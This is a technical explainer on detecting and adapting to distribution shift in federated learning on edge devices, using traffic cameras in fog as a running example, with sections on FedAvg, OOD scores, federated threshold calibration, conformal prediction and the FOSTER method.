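# Federated out-of-distribution detection and adaptation on edge devices

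## What distribution shift means in a federated system

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay spread across many devices or institutions. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the updated copy to a central server, which merges the copies. The clients are often edge devices, such as phones, cameras and sensors, which process data at the source and usually have little memory and an unreliable connection. Eventually the model receives inputs unlike its training data, and the device has to detect the change and perhaps adapt to it, usually without anyone to supply correct labels. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

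As a running example, suppose a city has several hundred traffic cameras, each with a small computer that runs a classifier to sort passing vehicles into cars, trucks, buses and bicycles. The city trains the classifier across the cameras over one summer, keeping the footage on each camera. The summer is clear, apart from some sea mist at the harbour. In November thick fog settles over the whole city and the classifier starts making mistakes.

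### One round of FedAvg

The basic training algorithm is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. The server holds the current model parameters $w_t$, the numbers that fix what the model outputs. Camera $k$ holds $n_k$ labelled images. One round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random subset $S_t$ of the cameras and sends each of them $w_t$.
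2. Each chosen camera splits its images into small batches. For each batch $b$ it moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ measures the error and $\eta$ is the step size. It may go through its images several times.
3. Each chosen camera sends its new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$ to the server.
4. The server averages them, weighting each camera by its amount of data:

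$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\; w_{t+1}^{k}$$

The original pseudo-code sums over all clients, though only the chosen ones have returned anything. The version above divides by the chosen clients' total data, so the weights add up to one. With three cameras holding 100, 300 and 600 images, the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the camera with 100 images is the misty one at the harbour, mist has little influence on the result.

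The shared starting point in step 1 matters. McMahan and colleagues averaged two recognisers of handwritten digits that had started from different random parameters, and got a bad model. When both started from the same parameters and then trained on different data, the average had a lower error over the full training set than either model alone. The long stretch of local training in step 2 reduces communication. FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a baseline that averages after every step.

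So each device sends the server its new parameters and the image count the server needs to weight them, while the images and labels stay on the device. The parameters can still carry information about the images, since they depend on them. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple model that counts words, where the update can reveal exactly which words a person typed.

### Four kinds of shift

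The images $x$ at a camera and their correct labels $y$ follow a joint distribution that factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(y|x)\,p(x) = p(x|y)\,p(y)$. Here $p(y|x)$ is the labelling rule, $p(x)$ describes the overall look of the images, $p(x|y)$ describes the look of each class, and $p(y)$ gives the class proportions.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays | At the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
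| Covariate | $p(x)$ | $p(y\|x)$ | Fog turns everything grey and blurred, but a car is still a car |
| Label | $p(y)$ | $p(x\|y)$ | A diverted route triples the share of buses, each of which looks as before |
| Semantic | $p(y)$ gives weight to a class outside the known set, so $p(x)$ changes too | The known classes look as before | Electric scooters appear on the road |
| Concept | $p(y\|x)$ | $p(x)$ can stay exactly as it was | The city moves pickups from "car" to "truck" |

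The November fog is covariate shift. *Shift Happens* (Bhope, Venkateswaran et al., 2025) uses nearly the same case, a classifier trained on clear-weather images that then meets fog or rain. The condition that $p(y|x)$ stays the same has to be read loosely here, because an image of thick fog may have had zero probability all summer, in which case the training data contain nothing about its label. People mean that the labelling rule carries over, so that someone at the roadside would still call the object a car.

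Papers use inconsistent names for distribution shifts. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, uses "concept drift" for a change in $p(x|y)$, such as snow on parked cars, and "concept shift" for a change in $p(y|x)$. *FedBN* (2021) instead uses "concept shift" for a change in $p(x|y)$. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) has a single heading for "semantic (label) shift". These are differences in terminology. If every class looks foggier while the class proportions stay the same, then $p(x|y)$ has changed, and so in general has the mixture $p(x) = \sum_y p(x|y)\,p(y)$, whatever the shift is called. It is safer to check which distribution has changed than to rely on the name.

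Different kinds of shift call for different behaviour. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as separate axes. A semantic shift detector flags objects of unknown categories, while a covariate shift detector flags familiar categories in a form, such as night-time images, that will probably reduce accuracy. The city would like the model to classify familiar objects correctly even in fog, but the model should decline to classify a scooter because none of its four outputs is correct.

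*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) attributes concept shift to a change in the definition of a label. When the city reclassifies pickups, the images do not change, so no calculation on unlabelled images can detect the shift. Bhope and colleagues restrict their system to covariate and label shift partly for this reason.

### Differences between clients and changes over time

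*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes federated data as drawn in two stages, first a client $i$ from a distribution $\mathcal{Q}$ over the available clients, then an example from that client's own distribution $\mathcal{P}_i(x,y)$. Non-IID data usually means that $\mathcal{P}_i$ differs from $\mathcal{P}_j$. For example, only the harbour camera records mist, and one camera stands outside a bus station while another stands by a park. These differences exist during training, before anything has changed. *NIPD* (2023), a person-detection benchmark built on real client differences, includes clients where the same label corresponds to different features, and describes this as common in video surveillance.

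Differences between clients are harmless in principle if they affect only how the images look, because one labelling rule still fits every client and a single global model is a sensible goal. That goal no longer makes sense when clients use different labelling rules. *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (2026) includes a test in which one group of clients labels digits as odd or even while another labels them as below or above five. FedAvg then averages models whose outputs mean different things, and the resulting model suits neither group. Two boroughs that label pickups differently would cause a milder version of this problem.

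The distribution $\mathcal{P}_i$ can also change after deployment, so one camera's images in November differ from its images in July. Bhope and colleagues distinguish sudden shift, such as after someone recalibrates a sensor, from gradual drift, such as when hardware wears out. Fog arriving overnight causes a sudden shift, while grime building up on a lens causes gradual drift. To imitate such changes, *Fed-ADE* (2026) varies the class proportions or the severity of image corruption on each client along linear, sine, square or random schedules. In a real federation, clients will change at different times, and the server cannot look at their images to see which have changed. Averaging in updates from a camera in fog can then make the model worse for cameras in clear air.

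The set of clients taking part in training can also shift. Phones typically train at night, when they are idle and charging, so their time zone affects when they contribute data. A solar-powered camera that trained only on a full battery would contribute mostly on sunny days, so fog would be missing from the training data.

### One image or a whole stream

A detector can judge images one at a time or as a group, and neither judgement replaces the other. Under label shift, for example, buses might go from 10% of traffic to 60%. Each bus still looks ordinary, so a detector that judges one image at a time has nothing to flag. Detecting the change requires counting classes over many images. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) leaves label shift out of its tests on similar grounds, because label shift reweights the classes, while covariate and semantic shift act on the inputs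 themselves.

In the reverse case, a single scooter appears among 10,000 images. It changes the class proportions by 0.01 percentage points, too little to show up in any summary of the stream, but the device still has to respond to that image immediately.

Fog would probably show up both in single images and across a window of images. A single grey image could be caused by November fog or by a passing lorry's exhaust. A window of images can distinguish the two, but collecting it delays detection. The window also has to be longer than its frame count suggests, because consecutive video frames are highly correlated, and 500 frames from one minute amount to far fewer than 500 independent observations.

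### Out of whose distribution?

When a model has a single training set, that set is the obvious reference for deciding whether an input is out of distribution. A federated system has at least two possible references, one client's data and the combined data of all clients, and researchers have built detectors based on each.

Suppose three cameras take part in federated training. Camera A, at the harbour, has only cars and trucks in its training images. Camera B, at the bus station, has cars and buses, and camera C, by the park, has cars and bicycles. The federation as a whole therefore has all four classes. If a bus drives past camera A, its class is missing from that camera's training images but present in the federation's.

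| Input | Reference: that camera's own data | Reference: data of all three cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Bus at camera A | OOD | ID |
| Bus at camera B | ID | ID |
| Scooter at camera A | OOD | OOD |

Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Turning the Curse of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning into a Blessing*, take the local view. Their method, FOSTER, treats classes that a client lacks but other clients hold as natural OOD samples for that client, and trains each client's detector on synthetic stand-ins for them. *FedOS* (2022) had already added samples of an "unknown" class to local training, but to improve classification. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FOOGD*, take the global view, in which only inputs outside every client's classes count as OOD and a detector should avoid flagging classes that some other client has. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FedSDWC*, also take the global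 view, with cats and dogs as the known classes and cows and horses as the new ones.

Knowing which classes a device can predict resolves much of this dispute. In FOSTER, each client has its own final layer, which turns features into class scores and learns only the local classes. With such a layer, camera A would have to call the bus a car or a truck, so flagging it is right. If camera A instead runs a shared model with a working output for buses, flagging the bus wastes what the model learned from camera B, which was the point of training together. Problems arise when a detector designed for one kind of system is installed in the other.

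In a middle case, the setting of *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026), every client predicts over all the federation's classes, including those for which it has no training examples. A client can have a low error on its own mix of data but a high error when every class counts equally. For example, Camera A could classify harbour traffic very accurately and still misread every bus, even though its model has an output for buses.

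The published tests do little to settle the disagreement. Yu and colleagues test each client on its own classes against image sets that are foreign to every client, and both camps would classify those inputs the same way. The tests don't include a case like the bus at camera A, which the two camps classify differently.

Whether fog counts as new also depends on the reference. The harbour camera recorded mist all summer, so a foggy street is new to camera B but at least partly familiar to the federation. *Federated Learning with New Knowledge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines new features as ones that no client has met before, so by that standard camera B's first mist is not new. *Adaptive Dual-Weighting Framework for Federated Learning via Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a third reference, the current global model. It treats a client's own training samples as OOD-like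 when the model has low confidence in them. Since the model changes every round, an image that is OOD-like early in training may not be later.

### The usual test material

Researchers rarely test these methods on a real camera network. They usually divide a standard image dataset among simulated clients and introduce the shift from another source. CIFAR-10, one such dataset, has 60,000 small images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has 100 classes.

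CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C test covariate shift with corrupted copies of the original test images. They follow the method of *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), which applies each type of corruption at five severities. The fog corruption, for example, overlays a random cloud-like pattern without accounting for distance, although real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) counts 19 types of corruption in the CIFAR version and warns that they do not cover all real-world variation. Studies often use fewer types. The main comparisons by Liao and colleagues, for instance, test covariate shift only with changes in brightness.

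For semantic shift, researchers use unrelated image sets, such as house numbers (SVHN), surface textures, or indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN, iSUN and Places365). These differ from CIFAR in subject, framing and collection method. A scooter at camera A differs only in subject, since the lens, road and light are the same.

Two numbers summarise how well a detector separates the two groups. The detector gives each input a score $s(x)$, higher for more familiar inputs. AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input,

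$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{ID}}) > s(x_{\text{OOD}})\big),$$

with ties counting half. A perfect detector gets 100% and a coin toss 50%. FPR95 fixes a threshold: set it so that 95% of ID inputs pass as familiar, then report the share of OOD inputs that also pass. Lower is better.

A high AUROC against an unrelated image set may be poor evidence of how a detector will handle scooters. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) compares detectors fitted with images from the same OOD set used in the test and detectors fitted with images from other OOD sets only. For a linear detector on CIFAR-100 features, AUROC was 94.5% in the first case and 74.7% in the second. A score that required no fitting reached 80.8%, so the fitted detector had learned to recognise a particular image collection and became worse at detecting anything else. Tuning a single constant on a designated validation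 set did not cause this problem. The tests were not federated, but federated studies use the same kind of image sets, and the warning applies to any detector trained on real OOD images.

In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) gave each of 100 simulated clients 500 CIFAR-10 images, with a different mix of classes for each client. They drew each client's class proportions $q$ from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions, with $q \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the overall class mix. Clients approach the overall mix as $\alpha$ grows, and a single class each as $\alpha$ approaches zero. With five clients per round and one local pass over the data, FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35% under strong skew, compared with 86.0% for training on pooled data. Carrying over some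 of the previous rounds' movement in the averaging step kept accuracy above 75%, so much of that loss came from the optimiser.

Detection suffers as well. Liao and colleagues trained plain FedAvg on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and tested it against LSUN-C, a set of cropped scene photographs, using the model's highest class probability as the score:

| $\alpha$ | Accuracy on clean images | AUROC | FPR95 |
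|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68.0% | 58.1% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 86.6% | 84.2% | 43.7% |
| 5.0 | 86.5% | 85.4% | 38.2% |

Going from 5.0 to 0.5 worsens detection only slightly. At 0.1 the detector is not far above chance, and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images also accepts 83% of unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding AUROCs are 67.2%, 70.9% and 70.6%, so skew made less difference, mostly because detection was poor to begin with.

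The parameter $\alpha$ controls only class proportions, so a Dirichlet split produces label shift between clients but not the changes in image appearance that mist or a dirty lens would cause. The same value can also produce different skews in different papers, because some implementations draw a mix of classes for each client and others divide each class among the clients. Yu and colleagues don't use a Dirichlet distribution and instead give each of their 100 CIFAR-10 clients three classes.

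## Scoring an input and setting the alarm threshold

To decide whether an image is familiar, a device computes a score from the model it already runs and compares that score with a threshold, which is a single stored number. Computing the score takes little more computation than an ordinary prediction. Choosing a threshold that works for several hundred cameras with different views is harder.

### Three scores

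A classifier first turns an image $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$. Its final layer then turns the features into one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, and the simplest score is the largest of them, the maximum softmax probability:

$$s_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_y \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{i} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed replacing this with the energy, which uses the same logits:

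$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i} e^{f_i(x)}$$

Familiar images should have low energy, so the score is $-E(x)$. Three made-up images for a three-class model show how the two scores differ:

| Logits | Top probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 2, 1) | 0.976 | −6.02 |
| (1, −3, −4) | 0.976 | −1.02 |
| (5.5, 5.5, 1) | 0.497 | −6.20 |

In the top two rows, the other logits lie 4 and 5 below the largest. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so it gives both images the same probability even though every logit is five units lower in the second row. Liu and colleagues show this with the identity $\log s_{\text{max}}(x) = E(x) + \max_y f_y(x)$. Familiar images tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit, so the two terms partly cancel. In one of their examples, a familiar CIFAR-10 image and an unfamiliar house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

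The bottom row shows the opposite failure. The model gives two classes similar probabilities, so the top probability is low and reflects the uncertainty, but the energy score ranks this image as the most familiar of the three. So neither score can be better on every input.

The measured results are also mixed. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and six unfamiliar image sets, Liu and colleagues cut average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% by switching from the softmax score to the energy score. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and on textures softmax had the higher AUROC, 88.5% against 85.2%. Energy still had the lower FPR95 on textures, so the choice of score can depend on the metric. Yu and colleagues use energy in their training penalty but score test images with the maximum softmax probability.

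Mahalanobis distance works one layer earlier, on the features. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, set out the standard recipe. Average the training features of each class to get a class mean $\hat\mu_c$, then pool all the deviations from those means into one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, which records how the features vary together. The squared distance from a new image to class $c$, and the resulting score, are

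$$d_c(x) = (\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c), \qquad s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c d_c(x)$$

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar images vary little. If two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25, an image two units from the mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 1, while an image two units from the mean along the second has a squared distance of 16.

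Softmax and energy scores need no storage beyond the classifier and the threshold. Mahalanobis distance also needs the class means and the matrix. ResNet-18, a small image network, has 512 features in its last feature layer. With four classes, the means take 2,048 numbers and the matrix takes 262,144, or about 1 MB in total at four bytes each. A device also can't compute a mean for a class that is missing from its own data. The harbour camera, for example, has no bus images, so a passing bus would probably be far from every mean it has stored.

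### Which scores have held up

Recent centralised studies favour distances between features, with some reservations. Kim and Yoon noticed that a familiar image usually lies close to one class mean and far from the others, while an unfamiliar one is more equally distant from all of them. Adding the variance of these distances to the score gave them the best results on CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, their method beat the other Mahalanobis variants, but they don't claim it was the best method overall.

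Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, combined features from an early and a late layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Average AUROC was 94.8%, against 89.7% for a detector based on the distance to the nearest training images. Adding a training penalty that pulls each class into a tighter cluster improved classification but lowered AUROC to 93.7%. The comparison with other methods is less convincing because Ray trained a final scoring step on 5,000 house-number images and then used other images from the same collection as one of three test sets, which gave the method the advantage that Lee and Kang warned about.

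None of these tests were run in a federated setting. Federated training on skewed client data may produce poorer features, and distance scores based on those features may then no longer outperform the others. It seems sensible to compare several scores on the federation's own model, especially as the softmax and energy scores add almost no computation.

### Setting the threshold from familiar images

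The usual rule uses only ID images held out from training and sets the threshold $\tau$ so that 95% of them score above it. With 1,000 held-out images, $\tau$ is about the 50th-lowest score. Using training images instead would make the threshold too strict, because the model is usually more confident on them.

This sets the false-alarm rate on familiar images at about 5%, but it doesn't determine how many unfamiliar images go undetected. It's also noisy for a device with little data. With 100 held-out images, the true false-alarm rate will typically be off by about 2 percentage points. With 1,000 images, the error shrinks to about 0.7 points.

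Pooling the held-out scores of all clients reduces the noise but can hide a high false-alarm rate at one client. For example, if nine cameras are in clear air and a tenth is at a harbour, where mist lowers the scores, a single threshold might accept 99% of familiar images at the nine clear cameras and 59% at the harbour. With equal traffic at each camera, the average is 95%, which meets the server's target, but the harbour camera raises an alarm on 41% of its familiar images.

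Giving each camera its own threshold keeps the false-alarm rate fixed at every camera, but the harbour threshold must be lowered to accept misty cars, so more scooters will be accepted as familiar there. Cameras with few held-out images also go back to having noisy thresholds. Separate thresholds are partly unavoidable when clients have their own final layers, as in the method of Yu and colleagues, because logits from two such layers can sit at different levels. An energy of −5 may therefore be ordinary on one client and unusual on another.

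### Estimating a shared quantile without sending data

If the city wants a shared threshold, it needs a quantile of the scores spread across all the cameras. The 95% quantile, for example, is the value with 95% of the scores below it.

Averaging the cameras' own quantiles gives the wrong cut-off. Suppose familiar images have distances spread evenly from 0 to 10 at one camera and from 0 to 100 at another. Their 95% quantiles are 9.5 and 95, which average about 52. That cut-off accepts every familiar image at the first camera and 52% at the second, or 76% overall. The correct pooled cut-off is 90. *Federated Conformal Predictors for Distributed Uncertainty Quantification* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports this bias on photographs of skin conditions, where averaged quantiles missed the intended rate at some settings.

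A slower method finds the pooled quantile by search. The server proposes a cut-off, each camera reports how many of its scores fall below it, and the server moves the cut-off until the total reaches 95% of all scores. This amounts to minimising a loss whose slope depends only on those counts. *Federated Statistical Analysis* (2023) describes this approach and its weakness, which is that the slope changes at every data value, so enough queries can recover the original values. *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (2023) smooths the loss and adds privacy-preserving noise to the search, which makes the quantile slightly inexact.

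Lu and colleagues avoid the repeated queries by using a summary called a T-Digest. Each client sorts its scores, merges neighbours into clusters, and sends the mean and weight of each cluster. The clusters are small at the extremes, where alarm thresholds usually fall, and larger in the middle. The server merges the summaries and estimates the quantile from them. In the skin-condition test, the result closely matched the one from pooled scores.

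Wen, Simeone and Xing (2026) show in *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* that such a summary gives the share of scores below any value to within $\sin(\pi/\delta)$, where $\delta$ controls the number of clusters. This bound is about 12.5 percentage points for $\delta = 25$ and 1.3 points for $\delta = 250$. They also warn that the summaries can expose approximate score distributions and carry no formal privacy guarantee.

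The methods that need the least communication have each client send a single threshold, sometimes with a sample count. *One-Shot Federated Conformal Prediction* (2023) takes a quantile of the clients' quantiles, choosing both levels so that the final false-alarm rate meets its target. The follow-up, *Marginal and training-conditional guarantees in one-shot federated conformal prediction* (2024), states the assumption that all calibration data come from the same distribution, whichever client holds them, which is not true of the city's cameras.

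### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the held-out threshold a guarantee if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this is a weaker condition than independence, since exchangeable data must share a distribution but may depend on one another.

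If 99 held-out images and one new familiar image are exchangeable, the new image's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five lowest. An alarm that goes off whenever a new image scores below the fifth-lowest held-out image therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. This holds even if the model is bad, although a bad model would miss most of the unfamiliar scooters.

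Most of the literature applies the same reasoning to labels. Instead of one answer, the device outputs a set of classes meant to contain the correct one. It takes four steps:

1. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, say 10%.
2. For each of $n$ labelled calibration images, compute how badly the true label fits, for example $a_i = 1 - p(y_i|x_i)$, where $p$ is the softmax probability.
3. Let $\hat q$ be the value at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ when the $a_i$ are in ascending order. With 99 images, that is the 90th.
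4. For a new image, output every class $y$ with $1 - p(y|x) \le \hat q$.

If $\hat q = 0.8$, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. A hazy image with probabilities of 0.55 for car, 0.30 for truck, 0.10 for bus and 0.05 for bicycle would get the set {car, truck}. *FedCF* (2025) gives the guarantee as

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(y \in \mathcal{C}(x)\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

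where $\mathcal{C}(x)$ is the set. The upper limit also requires that scores don't tie. The probability in the middle is the coverage, and it is an average over images. Coverage can be 99% on cars and 60% on bicycles and still meet a 90% target. The guarantee doesn't help with scooters either, because no set drawn from the four known classes can contain the right answer.

### Coverage across clients

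Clients in a federation hold different data, so their images are not exchangeable even before any drift. When Lu and colleagues gave 20 clients five CIFAR-100 classes each and calibrated on one client alone, coverage was right for that client but too low across the rest. Their remedy assumes only that a new image comes from client $k$ with probability $\lambda_k$ and is then exchangeable with that client's calibration images. With $K$ clients, $n_k$ calibration images at client $k$, $N$ in total, and $\lambda_k$ proportional to $n_k + 1$, the server uses the score at rank $\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+K) \rceil$ as the threshold. Coverage then lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+K/(N+K)$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, ten cameras with 99 calibration images each would use the 900th of 990 scores and get coverage between 90% and 91%.

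That guarantee holds for the mixture of clients, so the harbour camera could still fall far short. Wen and colleagues measured the gap on CIFAR-10 with five clients and a 90% target. They defined four overlapping groups by the class the model predicts, and compared one global threshold with a threshold that depends on the group:

| | Overall | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
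| One global threshold | 90.2% | 88.0% | 85.6% | 90.6% | 93.6% |
| Group-dependent threshold | 90.6% | 90.3% | 90.2% | 90.5% | 90.6% |

For the second row, each client sends a separate T-Digest for every combination of groups in its data, and the server fits a threshold built from one term per group. Someone has to name the groups in advance, such as "harbour" and "night" for the cameras, so a problem that nobody anticipated would stay hidden in the average.

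In *Conformalized Neural Networks for Federated Uncertainty Quantification under Dual Heterogeneity*, Nguyen, Wang and Ku (2026) go back to averaging the clients' thresholds, weighted by sample size. They acknowledge that this average isn't the pooled quantile, and they offer no finite-sample guarantee. On CIFAR-10 with a 95% target, their six clients had coverage between 95.8% and 96.6%, with prediction sets averaging 5.8 of the ten classes. The quantile-of-quantiles method typically output all ten classes, which always includes the true class but doesn't narrow down the options. The clients had different models and calibration data but shared one training set and one test set, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for a client with unusual traffic.

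Skewed training data often leads to large prediction sets. At a 90% target on CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues got sets 3.5 times as large from a FedAvg model as from a model trained on pooled data. Another federated training method reduced the ratio to 1.2, so improving the model shrank the sets far more than any change to the threshold would have.

### What shift does to the guarantee

When November's images no longer match the calibration images, the coverage guarantee fails. For a threshold computed from pooled calibration data, Nguyen and colleagues show that coverage can miss its target by at most the total variation distance between calibration and test data, plus $1/(N+1)$. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. At a distance of 0.3, coverage with a 90% target could fall to roughly 60% in the worst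 case. If every new image shows fog too thick to have occurred in summer, the distance is 1 and the bound no longer guarantees any coverage.

Under covariate shift, reweighting can restore the guarantee. If misty images are five times as common in the new data as in the calibration data, each misty calibration score counts five times. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, give a general framework in which standard and weighted methods differ in the distribution they assume for the data once part of the information is known. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) notes that weighting accounts for covariate shift when the shift is known. The difficulty is that a camera has to estimate how much more or less common each kind of image has become.

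Vejling, Mazoyer and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity*, use this idea to give each client its own coverage. To calibrate camera B with the harbour's data, the federation trains a small classifier to tell the two cameras' images apart. If it gives an image probability $g$ of coming from B, the weight is $\omega = g/(1-g)$. The weights also reveal how much the borrowed data are worth, through an effective sample size

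$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \omega_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \omega_i^2}$$

If B now sees only mist and ten of the harbour's 100 calibration images are misty, those ten carry nearly all the weight, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 10. Earlier weighting schemes, such as the one in *Efficient Conformal Prediction under Data Heterogeneity* (2023), correct average coverage but do not account for the precision lost when $n_{\text{eff}}$ is small.

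Vejling and colleagues tested 11 clients on nine datasets with a 90% target. Most of the datasets were numerical prediction tasks, and one was corrupted CIFAR-10:

| Calibration | Lowest coverage on any dataset | Coverage, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Classes per set, corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local data only | 89.2% | 89.2% | 8.9 of 10 |
| Quantile of quantiles | 84.2% | 89.4% | 9.0 of 10 |
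| Earlier weighting | 85.2% | 85.2% | 8.6 of 10 |
| Their weighting | 90.3% | 90.3% | 9.1 of 10 |

Their method is the only one of these four to reach the target everywhere, but on the image data it does so by listing nine out of ten classes, which would be useless at a roadside. Each client had only 50 training images, so the model was probably very weak. The method also requires the other clients to send a new quantile for every new image. A version that communicates only once, before use, had coverage between 88.2% and 90.3%.

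Vejling and colleagues state that a poor estimate of the density ratio undermines the correction. Their theory also assumes the ratio is bounded. This assumption fails when no client has recorded thick fog, because there are then no foggy calibration images to weight. *Federated Conditional Conformal Prediction via Generative Models* (2025) instead trains an invertible model that maps each client's data to a reference distribution, where the calibration takes place. This learned mapping replaces the density ratio, but it could also fail on thick fog.

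### How many alarms are right

A threshold that works as intended can still produce mostly false alarms when OOD images are rare. Suppose 10,000 images arrive, 100 of them OOD. The threshold accepts 95% of ID images, and the detector's FPR95, the share of OOD images it wrongly accepts at that threshold, is 17.8%. The detector then flags 495 ID images and about 82 OOD images, so about 86% of its alarms are false.

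| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD images | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| ID images | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 577 | 9,423 | 10,000 |

Only 82 of the 577 alarms are right, or about one in seven. If $\pi$ is the share of OOD images, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FPR95})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FPR95}) + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

A better scoring method hardly helps at this threshold. A detector that caught all 100 OOD images would still raise 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be for an OOD image. Accepting 99% of ID images would cut the false alarms to 99, but the detector would miss more OOD images.

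The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common OOD images are. If one image in 10,000 shows a scooter, roughly one alarm in 600 is correct. If fog makes half of all images OOD, and the detector catches them at the same rate as scooters, 94% of alarms are correct. AUROC and FPR95 don't change, because neither depends on this frequency.

One practical response is to spend more computation only on the few inputs that look suspicious, as *CITADEL* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) does to detect radio jamming in factory networks. A model with 1,362 parameters screens every signal on the sensor itself and passes suspicious ones to a larger machine, which combines energy, feature distance and reconstruction error. *CITADEL* sets its anomaly thresholds by cross-validation on ID data alone. It caught 97.1% of unseen kinds of attack and raised false alarms on 0.4% of harmless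 signals. At those rates, the 10,000 images would produce about 97 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so roughly seven in ten alarms would be correct. A camera network may have a higher false-alarm rate, because jamming adds energy to a radio signal and may be much easier to spot than a scooter among bicycles.

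## Training a detector across clients without pooling data

The scores described so far come from a classifier trained only on familiar images. Detection usually improves if training also includes examples to reject, but a camera has no unfamiliar images to train on and can't use footage from other cameras. FOSTER instead generates synthetic examples of the classes a client lacks. FOOGD needs no examples to reject, because it learns where the features of familiar images lie and flags images whose features fall elsewhere.

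### FOSTER: generating the missing classes

Yu and colleagues started from an experiment on pooled data. They trained a classifier on five CIFAR-10 classes and used the other five as examples to reject. It then separated its own classes from pictures of textures, which it had never met, better than an ordinary classifier did. In a federation those other five classes would sit on other clients, so FOSTER generates features for them. For camera A, which has only cars and trucks, one round goes like this:

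1. The cameras train a shared feature extractor, each with its own final layer for its own classes. The server averages the models it gets back, which gives it a global final layer $H$ covering all four classes.
2. The server trains a generator $G$, a network that takes a class $y$ and some random noise $\epsilon$ and outputs a feature vector. It adjusts $G$ until $H$ assigns each vector to the requested class, by minimising the classification error of $H(G(y,\epsilon))$ against $y$. This step uses no images.
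3. Camera A downloads the generator and produces feature vectors for buses and bicycles.
4. It fits a bell curve to each generated class and keeps only vectors whose density lies between two limits. The upper limit removes the most typical buses, which soon become too easy to reject, and the lower limit removes vectors that are mostly noise.
5. Camera A trains on its own images as usual, with an added penalty on the vectors it kept.

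The penalty comes from an earlier method called Outlier Exposure. If $h_1, \dots, h_C$ are the logits for camera A's own $C$ classes, it is

$$\ell_{\text{reject}}(z) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{h_i(z)} - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} h_i(z)$$

The penalty is smallest when all the logits are equal. With three classes, logits of (6, 2, 1) give a penalty of 3.02 and logits of (3, 3, 3) give 1.10. Training therefore pushes the model towards equal probabilities for car and truck when it receives the features of a bus, and at test time a low top probability marks an input as out-of-distribution. (Yu and colleagues print the first term with the opposite sign, which is probably a misprint because it would reward ever larger logits.) Since the generated vectors never pass through the feature extractor, the penalty acts directly only on the final layer.

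The main test used 100 clients, each with about 500 images from three CIFAR-10 classes. Across six unfamiliar image sets, FOSTER's average AUROC was 90.9%, compared with 88.3% for the plain softmax score and 79.7% for VOS, which makes outliers from the edges of a client's own classes. Those edges are hard to estimate with fewer than 170 images per class.

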